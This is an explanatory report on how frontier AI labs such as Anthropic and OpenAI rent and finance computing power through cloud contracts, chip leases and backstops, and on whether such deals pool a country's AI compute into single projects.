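# Cloud rental and compute contracts as market-driven pooling of national AI compute

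## How AI companies rent computing power, and what pooling it would mean

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, which the companies that build those systems often do not own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent almost all of their chips. Both are frontier labs, meaning companies or divisions of companies that develop the most capable AI models. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are also frontier labs, but their parent companies own huge numbers of chips.

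Rental contracts therefore determine who uses a large part of the world's AI chips, and private companies mostly sign them without government instruction. Do these deals already direct a country's computing power to its leading AI projects? How quickly could they move it there if AI progress sped up sharply?

### What the chips do and how to count them

AI chips have thousands of small processing units that work in parallel, which makes them several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary processors at the matrix multiplications AI models rely on (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). Server makers fit the chips into racks, and fast networks join the racks into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can share one job.

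Labs use clusters for research, which means running experiments to find better methods; for training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers on very large amounts of data; and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Inference brings in most of the revenue. The same chips can often do all three. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, says in its *2025 Annual Report* that customers can switch capacity between training and inference as their needs change. A lab in a hurry could therefore free up chips for research by cutting back service to its own users before renting more.

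Compute is the usual word for the computing power of AI chips, and the compute that matters in a race is the part already installed and running. A plain count of chips says little about it, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, solves this by converting every stock of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance:

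H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak performance of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. This unit is imperfect because it relies on the peak performance listed on specification sheets, while the amount of useful work a chip does depends on the job.

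The other common measure of a data centre's size is its power capacity, the most electricity it can supply to its equipment, given in gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI prefers to count only the power for servers, networks and storage. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50%, so figures for the same site can differ by up to 50% depending on whether they include them. Data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of equipment power and about 1.02 million H100e. At full draw, the campus would use about as much electricity as the city of San Diego does on average.

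A gigawatt supplies more compute over time because newer chips do more with each watt. The estimates for OpenAI in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply roughly 0.5 million H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and 0.9 million two years later. Sites can also rank differently by power than by compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first by power, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranked Colossus 2, a SpaceX site with less power, first by compute. Most of these numbers are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

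Sales figures also overstate how much computing power is in use, because chips take time to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running at that date if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six.

### Owning, operating and using

The largest owners of data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All of them except Meta have large cloud businesses that rent computing power to other companies.

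Neoclouds are newer and smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The largest is CoreWeave, which had more than 850 megawatts of active power across 43 data centres at the end of 2025. Others include Lambda and Nscale.

The 71% figure measures ownership, which is a poor guide to use. When a lab rents a chip, Epoch AI counts it as the cloud company's. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore barely register as owners, although they are among the largest users in the world. Google's ownership figure overstates what its AI lab can use, because Google rents out a large part of its compute to outside customers and needs more for search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) tracks use separately for this reason.

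Operating the data centre is a third role, and another company may do it. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, but a chip owner does not always own or run the building. CoreWeave, for instance, puts its chips in leased buildings and warns investors that it could depend on the landlord to restore supply in a power cut. There can also be an intermediary, as when Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers.

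Each party has a different kind of control. The user decides what runs on the chips during the contract, and the owner decides who gets them afterwards. The operator decides neither, but the chips can't run without the power and cooling it provides.

### Forms of rental

The simplest arrangement is to pay by the hour. Cloud companies publish a price per GPU-hour (a GPU is the most common type of AI chip), and the customer stops paying when it stops using the chip. These prices change quickly. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, 22% more than a month earlier, while Nvidia's newer B200 cost $6.75. At the H100 price, renting 100,000 H100s for a year would cost about $2.9 billion, if that many were available. Hourly rental suits a start-up or a short experiment, but a frontier lab that depended on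 it could find no chips available when it needed them.

Larger customers reserve capacity instead. Carpinelli and colleagues describe negotiated contracts in which a customer commits to a minimum spend, often per year, in return for dedicated capacity and support. The terms are usually private, so published hourly prices show only part of what customers pay. Reservations can also be brief or cancellable at short notice, usually at a higher price.

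Most of CoreWeave's money is in take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave's committed contracts ran for about five years on average, and customers had ordered $60.7 billion of services that the company had yet to deliver, against revenue of $5.1 billion that year. These contracts share out existing chips and also help fund new ones, because lenders will advance money for chips that a customer has already promised to pay for. CoreWeave finances most of its construction this way. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), likewise treats take-or-pay commitments as one of the things that make project finance workable.

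Long commitments also make the market less flexible than it looks. Once a supplier has promised a cluster to one customer for five years, another customer cannot get it simply by bidding more. That customer has to wait for unclaimed capacity or persuade the current one to give some up.

In a chip lease, an investment vehicle buys chips and rents them out, using the rent to repay its lenders. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* describes an example from February 2026. The vehicle raised $3.5 billion of debt and $1.9 billion of equity, bought $5.4 billion of GPUs and leased them for five years to SpaceX, which had acquired the AI lab xAI. SpaceX guaranteed the payments. Such a promise by a third party to pay if the customer doesn't is called a backstop, and it lets a young company borrow using a richer company's credit.

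By late August 2026 Nvidia had announced a $500 billion leasing arrangement with large investment firms. Nvidia promised that the leased chips would keep at least 25% of their original value, which protects the lenders if prices collapse. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing* points out that leasing does not raise the number of new chips, because the factories that make them face the same limits however customers pay. Easier finance does change who can order chips, and perhaps who gets them first.

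### From a national total to a single project

Comparisons of national AI strength often add up all the chips in a country, but no single project can use that total. Suppose one country has ten million H100e and its largest AI project uses a tenth of them, while a second country has three million and its largest project uses half. The second country has the larger project, with 1.5 million H100e against one million. The result depends on the largest project's share, which is the compute used by a country's biggest AI project divided by the country's total compute.

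Pooling means bringing a large share of a country's compute under the control of one AI project. If a race depends on the strongest single project, a country's total compute matters only to the extent that the country can pool it. A country with a large enough lead in total compute can still have the strongest project while pooling a smaller share. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. By its figures, OpenAI alone was using more than that.

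"A country's compute" can mean the chips on its soil or the chips its companies own. The two differ because American hyperscalers build data centres in many countries. The difference matters most when a government wants to intervene, since its powers over a foreign company's chips at home differ from its powers over its own companies' chips abroad.

Compute can become concentrated in a few companies without being pooled. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five labs with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. In a simple projection by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them, grow a third faster than the world total, and use about 80% within five years. If they split that evenly, each would have 40%, and they would still be rivals, keeping their results from each other and repeating each other's experiments. A merger or a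 shared project would pool their compute.

Market-driven pooling happens through purchases and contracts. A lab with fast-growing revenue offers more for chips, suppliers accept, and other customers pay more or make do with less. There are signs of this in 2026. By May, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% over the year, and Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Under pooling by government order, officials would instead tell a cloud company whom to serve or take over the chips.

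Many arrangements fall between the two. Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate. These projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, although companies seem to own most of them. A fair test is whether the supplier could have refused. A subsidy changes the price, but the supplier can still refuse, which it can't do with an order.

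A lab that legally controls a great deal of compute may still be unable to use it as one machine. Its chips may be spread across a dozen places and include several makes, each needing its own software work. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Scattered chips serve users well and can run many separate experiments. Training one very large model is harder to spread out because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Larger single sites make this training easier, and the computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. But even a site of that size may divide its chips among several customers or many unrelated jobs.

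### Takeoff, and what to ask of each deal

A takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, mainly because AI systems do the AI research. It might last years or only months, and nobody knows whether or when one will happen.

The length matters because the compute a lab gains in ordinary times comes largely from new chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time for the computing power sold each quarter at about nine months. In a takeoff shorter than that, new data centres would arrive too late to help much, and a lab that wanted far more compute would have to get it from somebody already using it. Contracts signed at a calmer time can show how readily that happens, provided one asks the same things of each:

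- **Who gained compute?** The answer should count chips that are running and that the lab can use, since an announcement may describe capacity that is years away.
- **Who gave it up?** It may be a rival lab, a cloud company's smaller customers or the owner's own products. If the chips are new, nobody gave up a running chip, though another buyer may have lost a place in the queue.
- **How long did it take?** The useful measure is lead time, from signing the contract to having working chips.
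- **What did it cost?** Besides the price per hour, this includes any premium for speed and the years of payments the lab has promised.
- **Who could have stopped it?** A supplier can refuse to sell, a lender can refuse to finance, and a government may be able to block the deal or redirect the chips.

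## Anthropic's long contracts with Amazon, Google and smaller clouds

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Its annualised revenue was then less than $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and it owned almost no chips. Within a year it had reserved more than ten gigawatts of capacity and committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on compute.

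Anthropic could do this because it did not have to pay up front. Cloud companies and outside lenders buy most of the chips, and Anthropic pays rent for years once the chips arrive. Many of the terms became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a US company must publish before selling shares on a stock exchange. It filed amended versions on 2 and 10 November.

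### The main contracts

The oldest of the three big cloud contracts is with Microsoft. In November 2025 the companies announced $30 billion of spending and up to one gigawatt of capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), citing the 2 November amendment, reports a binding minimum of $44.9 billion, about 50% more than the announced spending. The contract period began in November 2026, a year after the signing.

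Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use more TPUs, the AI chips Google designs with the chip company Broadcom. It signed a hosting contract with Google in March 2026. On 6 April Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts this at five gigawatts, while InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives about 3.5 gigawatts for 2027 to 2031. The lower figure may cover only the chips Broadcom supplies.

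Anthropic signed a contract with Amazon in April 2026. The companies announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity, mostly on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

| Supplier | Signed | Contract period | Minimum payment | Announced capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | April 2026 | May 2026 to April 2036 | $110.0 billion | Up to 5 GW |
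| Google | March 2026, amended through October | April 2026 to July 2033 | $121.3 billion | About 5 GW, with Broadcom |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | November 2026 to June 2033 | $44.9 billion | Up to 1 GW |

Dividing the payments by the gigawatts would give misleading prices. Anthropic pays for many of its TPUs through separate leases, so the minimum payment to Google does not cover the whole five gigawatts, and capacity described as "up to" a given amount could be much less.

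Anthropic must pay the contract minimums even if it uses less. If it has spent only $100 billion with Google by July 2033, it still owes the remaining $21.3 billion. Amazon's contract also requires Anthropic to pay any shortfall, and Anthropic can leave early only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Under Microsoft's contract, Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

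Anthropic has also signed with smaller suppliers, including Nscale, Lambda and Volta. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) cites a $45 billion deal with Nscale, a British neocloud. Fluidstack, another young company, is arranging five data centres for Anthropic with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of equipment power. Much of that space will house TPUs that Anthropic leases from another supplier, so adding the data centres' capacity to that of the chips would count the same gigawatts twice.

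### What is running

Ten gigawatts of chips like those in use at the end of 2025 would equal about 9 million H100e, or at least half of all the AI compute running in the world at that time. But most of this capacity will arrive over several years, while everyone else's compute grows too.

The lead times are long even where Anthropic signed early. The TPUs in the April agreement start to arrive in 2027. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic has a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts in Kentucky from the data-centre developer TeraWulf, which will hand over the space during 2027 and 2028. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

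Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how much of the long-term capacity had arrived. The company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on capacity bought at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That leaves at most $4.9 billion for capacity used under its multi-year contracts, or less than $20 billion a year. The minimums with Google and Amazon alone average $27.5 billion a year. Payments may start low and rise, but a gap that large suggests that much of the long-term capacity had still not arrived by the end of September.

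Most of these chips are new, so Anthropic's long contracts mainly took places in the queue for them. Customers that can promise ten years of payments get chips before universities and start-ups that can't.

### How much Anthropic has promised

Press reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, mostly because they count different contracts.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put Anthropic's purchases of cloud computing at $475 billion or more. Four suppliers account for $389.9 billion of that total, which equals the sum of the minimums for Amazon and Microsoft, Google's minimum as of October ($114.5 billion) and up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia chips owned by SpaceX. The remaining $85 billion or so covers other suppliers, including Nscale and Lambda.

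In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) counted $417 billion of agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and twenty years. She added an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Kahn's higher total, up to $750 billion, includes chip leases. It is consistent with adding a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion and the upper TPU estimate of $150 billion to the $475 billion.

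The October version left the official total blank. The 2 November amendment put it at $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after the end of September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that the next amendment, eight days later, raised the total to $900.9 billion. Neither total includes the TPUs for 2028 to 2031, which bring Anthropic's plans to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

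About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The amount due by 2030 is a better guide to the strain on the company than the full total, which looks alarming beside one quarter's revenue but is spread over nearly two decades.

Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimums totaling $276.2 billion, or 31% of the $895.4 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The $125.2 billion lease is probably just as firm, since lenders to such leases depend on the rent for repayment, and including it raises the share to about 45%. The share Anthropic can't get out of is likely higher still, because the total also includes other leases and contracts with smaller clouds, but not all of its suppliers have such strict terms. SpaceX's first agreement with Anthropic, for example,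 lets either side cancel on ninety days' notice.

If its customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips they had been using, and it could switch those chips to research at little extra cost.

### How a chip lease works

Some of the largest commitments are chip leases. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged one for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. It worked like this:

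1. Anthropic agreed to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. A new company, AI XPV Platform, arranged to borrow $34.5 billion on the strength of that lease. An Apollo business called Atlas SP Partners put in another $800 million and became the owner, as the Chinese journalist 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, reported.
3. The new company buys the racks of chips as they become available. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.
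4. Anthropic pays rent, and the company uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go to the lenders in a fixed order, and Broadcom makes up what the better-protected lenders are still owed, to a maximum of $29 billion.

The loans come in three parts. Banks lent $6 billion at one percentage point above the US government's borrowing rate, and insurers and other large investors lent $24 billion at 5.75%. Broadcom backs both of these parts. The last $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because Broadcom doesn't back it and its lenders would be repaid last.

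Suppose Anthropic defaulted when the company still owed $20 billion to the protected lenders and $4.5 billion to the others, and the racks sold for $12 billion. The protected lenders would get all $12 billion from the sale and another $8 billion from Broadcom, while the others would get nothing.

The interest rates give an idea of what Broadcom's promise is worth. If the $24 billion had carried the same 8.5% rate as the $4.5 billion, the interest would have been $660 million a year higher with the loan fully drawn. Epoch AI treats the difference in rates as an upper limit on the promise's value, because part of it compensates the lenders of the $4.5 billion for their lower priority for repayment. The $4.5 billion also shows that some investors would lend against Anthropic's rent and the value of the chips without a backstop.

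A larger lease followed in October. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the same basic arrangement, with deliveries from 2027. A week earlier, Chang's *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (2026) reported what appears to be the same deal at about $60 billion for 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs, or roughly $40 billion per gigawatt for chips and networking.

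Broadcom's support covers only an amount equal to the senior loans, which rank first for repayment, although some coverage implied that it had guaranteed the whole $63 billion. Reuters, in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, put the senior loans at about $43.5 billion. That leaves about $19.5 billion without such support, more than four times the unsupported amount in June.

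The lenders also wanted a higher return. Blackstone, which is providing much of the unprotected money, was offered a total return above 10%, compared with 8.5% interest on the riskiest loans in June. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and the unprotected part is now 31% of the deal, up from 13%. But the higher return is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's expectation that repeated deals would make this kind of finance cheaper.

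The buildings are financed separately from the chips. Special-purpose companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion for Fluidstack's five sites, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt, so the chips cost several times as much as this debt. At one site, Lake Mariner, TeraWulf is constructing the buildings and Fluidstack will rent them for an initial ten years. Google has promised to step in if Fluidstack stops paying, and in return received the right to acquire shares in TeraWulf. The interest rate on the loan is still 7.75%, perhaps because Google's promise takes effect only when each lease begins, and construction could run late.

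For pooling, it matters that these deals were voluntary. Lenders could have refused Anthropic, and Broadcom could have kept its credit for other customers, but they agreed because they expected to make money. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to use the June model for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, with OpenAI among the customers.

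That conclusion depends heavily on Broadcom's credit. Its support for the two leases could reach about $72 billion. The credit rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the company's risk would rise if it made several such deals in a short time.

### Why suppliers invest in their customer

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Amazon invested $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. Suppliers also lend, and Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

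These companies have good commercial reasons. An investment helps a fast-growing customer pay for long contracts, and if the customer does well the shares rise too. Amazon and Google have another motive, since every large customer for Trainium or TPUs helps them recover the cost of designing their own chips and compete with Nvidia. (Google also competes with Anthropic in AI models, which makes its position more complicated.)

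The shares give business partners little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that these partners mainly hold non-voting stock. Their influence comes mostly from the contracts.

In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main US competition authorities, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the labs had agreed to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies got shares, some rights to revenue, and varying degrees of say over the labs' decisions.

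The staff worried that such deals could make it expensive for a lab to change clouds and could leave other developers short of compute and engineers. They also noted that a cloud company could learn sensitive technical and business information about a lab. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

Anthropic depends less on any single cloud now that it has large contracts with three clouds and several smaller ones, but it is also more tied to Amazon, because it can't end that contract before 2036 without paying. The prospectus warns investors about some of the problems the staff identified. Anthropic's suppliers might put their own AI products first when compute is short, or use what they learn about its needs to compete with it.

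The more common complaint is that the money goes in a circle. Amazon invests in Anthropic, which spends the money on Amazon's cloud. Amazon reports that spending as revenue and, if Anthropic's valuation rises, also reports a gain on its stake. This could make demand for chips look stronger than it is, and lenders might then finance data centres that nobody outside the circle will pay for.

The amounts suggest that these investments fund only a small part of Anthropic's payments to the cloud companies. Microsoft's investment is at most 11% of what Anthropic must pay Microsoft. Amazon's $25 billion, if Anthropic received all of it, would be 23% of what Anthropic must pay Amazon.

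So far Anthropic has paid for its compute largely with money from customers. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. It would have much less left if it were passing its investors' cash straight back to them as cloud fees. Some of its revenue comes from suppliers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft use Anthropic's models. Still, about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, including thousands that do not sell chips.

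The next few years are less certain. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72 in the third quarter. After the first $70.7 billion, Anthropic must pay an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030 under contracts it has already signed. If compute kept taking 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its pace that quarter. Williams (2026) also concluded in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

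Anthropic's customers have promised very little in comparison. In June they had committed to buy about $10.8 billion of its services in the future, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes, so that it can still pay if growth disappoints. It can also draw on its November 2026 share sale, which raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would cover a little more than a year's payments at the current rate.

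If that forecast proved too optimistic, Anthropic's suppliers would also be hurt. Anthropic's minimum accounts for about 19% of what Amazon's cloud customers have ordered but not yet received. The circle is dangerous mainly because the same few companies would lose a customer and money on their Anthropic shares at the same time, and Broadcom and Google would have to honor their backstops.

### Working with three kinds of chip

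Anthropic can sign with so many suppliers because it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It has also begun to use chips from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs. Few labs can use so many kinds of chips, and this ability has changed how much compute Anthropic can get.

A lab that could use only Nvidia chips would have to compete with almost everyone else for them. Anthropic can use whatever chips a supplier has, so it can make suppliers compete for its business. It can also run each job on the chip that does it most cheaply and move some work elsewhere if a data centre fails. This flexibility helps less when the shortage is in manufacturing, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the chips.

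Using several kinds of chip takes a lot of extra engineering. Code written for Nvidia's chips doesn't run on a TPU or a Trainium chip without changes. Engineers have to rewrite the parts that do the heavy calculations, tune them for each chip's memory and network, and check that the model gives equally good answers on all of them. Anthropic also built software that decides which jobs go to which chips, and describes it as the result of "years of significant investment". Anthropic can spread the cost of this work over gigawatts of computing capacity, but a small lab would struggle to justify it.

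Using several kinds of chips also gives engineers more places to look when something goes wrong. In September 2025 Anthropic's engineers explained why Claude had given some users worse answers for several weeks. One cause was a fault in the compiler for TPUs, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip.

The different chips also don't work together as one big machine, because Amazon, Google and Nvidia each network their chips differently. Anthropic would normally train its largest model on one kind of chip, so the size of its biggest training run depends on the largest group of matching, well-connected chips it can get. That group may be only a fraction of its total in H100e.

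If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased TPUs, only a lab that had already done the work to use TPUs could rent them, and few have. Google would be an obvious taker. With so few possible bidders, the racks might sell for much less than they cost, which makes Broadcom's backstop more valuable to the lenders who financed them.

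## OpenAI's move from Microsoft to Oracle, CoreWeave and other suppliers

OpenAI at first relied on one large supplier, Microsoft. When Microsoft made its third investment in OpenAI in January 2023, it named its cloud, Azure, as the exclusive provider for OpenAI's research, products and API, the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models (Microsoft, 2023). OpenAI therefore could not turn to another cloud provider if it wanted more chips than Microsoft would supply.

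By April 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts for more than ten gigawatts of capacity in the United States, much of it with companies other than Microsoft. Microsoft had to agree to each loosening of its contract with OpenAI, and it got something in return each time.

### From one cloud to any cloud

Microsoft first loosened its terms with OpenAI on 21 January 2025, the day President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture between OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Microsoft (2025) replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before taking it elsewhere. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, of undisclosed size, and kept its API there. GeekWire pointed out that the change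 allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle on Stargate.

OpenAI signed with CoreWeave within two months. Later in 2025 it began renting compute from Google, its rival in AI models, and agreed to its largest known contract, with Oracle.

In October 2025 Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy compute from anyone. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI, kept the API on its cloud (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement gave no schedule, but the bank UBS thought the purchases would probably take seven to eight years, at $30 billion to $35 billion a year, according to *Microsoft’s new OpenAI deal strengthens long-term Azure growth outlook* (2025). Within a week of the announcement, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

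A further Amazon deal followed in early 2026, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* puts at two gigawatts. But Microsoft said in a joint statement with OpenAI that Azure would handle every "stateless" API call, meaning one in which the model keeps no record of earlier requests, even if the call came out of OpenAI's work with Amazon. So if Azure ran short while Amazon had chips to spare, OpenAI could not move those calls to Amazon.

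The renegotiation of 27 April 2026 removed that restriction. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published, it can serve all its products from any cloud. Microsoft remains its main cloud partner, and new products appear on Azure first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, while OpenAI continues paying one to Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap.

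New contracts followed each of Microsoft's concessions within weeks, but the computing power took much longer to arrive. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on Oracle's cloud in Abilene, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It released the model in April 2026, fifteen months after Microsoft first loosened the terms. The full lead time was longer still, because construction at Abilene had begun in the spring of 2024, before OpenAI had the general right to buy elsewhere.

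### How Oracle builds for one customer

In the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, Oracle's order backlog jumped to $455 billion. CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* traces most of the increase to one five-year contract worth $300 billion. Press reports identified the customer as OpenAI and said the contract covers 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, with payments starting in 2027.

That is an average of $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion a year for each gigawatt. The annual average from this one customer is more than three times the $18 billion Oracle expected from all its cloud infrastructure customers in that financial year, when it expected total revenue of $67 billion.

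Oracle could not pay for this out of its earnings and had no empty data centres of the right size, so it relies on other companies to build them and on lenders to fund them. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, for example, the developer STACK Infrastructure is building a campus called Project Jupiter, with four large buildings and its own gas-fired power. Oracle promised to lease the campus before it existed. That promise helped the developers borrow about $18 billion from around 20 banks in 2025, according to *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026).

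Once a building is ready, Oracle fills it with chips and rents them to OpenAI. OpenAI's payments have to cover the cost of the chips and the rent Oracle owes the developers, who use it to repay the banks that financed the buildings. Oracle owes this rent whether or not OpenAI pays, so the banks depend directly on Oracle. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) describes OpenAI as "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating". Oracle takes more risk than Broadcom does in the Anthropic leases, because Broadcom pays only after a default and up to a fixed limit.

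Oracle has to raise the money for the chips itself:

- In February 2026 it planned to raise up to $50 billion in debt and shares during the calendar year. Its own shares rose on the news, then fell after the company declared itself "highly confident" that OpenAI could raise funds, as Roytburg reported in *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’* (2026).
- It later announced another $40 billion for its new financial year, according to The Daily Upside's *Will Wall Street Stomach Oracle’s Costly AI Transformation?* The two periods overlap, so the sums may overlap as well.
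- In November it sold $20 billion of debt and shares, which it called its final capital raise for this round of investment (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026).

On 20 November Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract, including vendor financing, in which equipment suppliers help fund the purchase of their equipment. Oracle doesn't expect to take in more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 financial year (December 2027 to May 2028).

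Lenders now see Oracle as a much riskier borrower. In late November 2025, insuring $100 of its debt against default cost about $1 a year. A year later it cost about $3. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to one step above junk. Dubitsky thinks it should be six steps lower still. He estimates that about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog depends on OpenAI, an amount almost exactly equal to the $300 billion contract.

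Dubitsky is a committed critic, and his calculation of Oracle's debt is much harsher than the rating agencies'. Oracle's successful fundraising makes the data centres more likely to be built, but it doesn't refute him, because Oracle is still just as dependent on OpenAI to pay for them.

### How CoreWeave borrows against a contract

OpenAI made three agreements with CoreWeave in 2025, worth about $22 billion in total. *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025) reports a five-year contract worth nearly $12 billion in March and up to $4 billion more in May, payable through 2029. The third agreement, in September, was worth up to $6.5 billion.

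The March deal also gave OpenAI a stake in CoreWeave. CoreWeave badly needed another big customer, because Microsoft had accounted for nearly two-thirds of its revenue in 2024.

CoreWeave had little money of its own to spend on this scale. *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) lists $14 billion of CoreWeave debt and another $39.1 billion of future data-centre leases. Against these obligations, CoreWeave had $56 billion of orders in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI's contracts were equal to about 40% of that.

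Much like the investors in Anthropic's chip leases, a neocloud typically borrows against such orders, but it does so through its own subsidiary, which holds one customer's contract and the chips needed to fulfill it. The subsidiary pays its running costs and repays its lenders before passing any money to the parent company. Lenders usually want to be repaid by the time the contract ends, because nobody knows what five-year-old chips will be worth.

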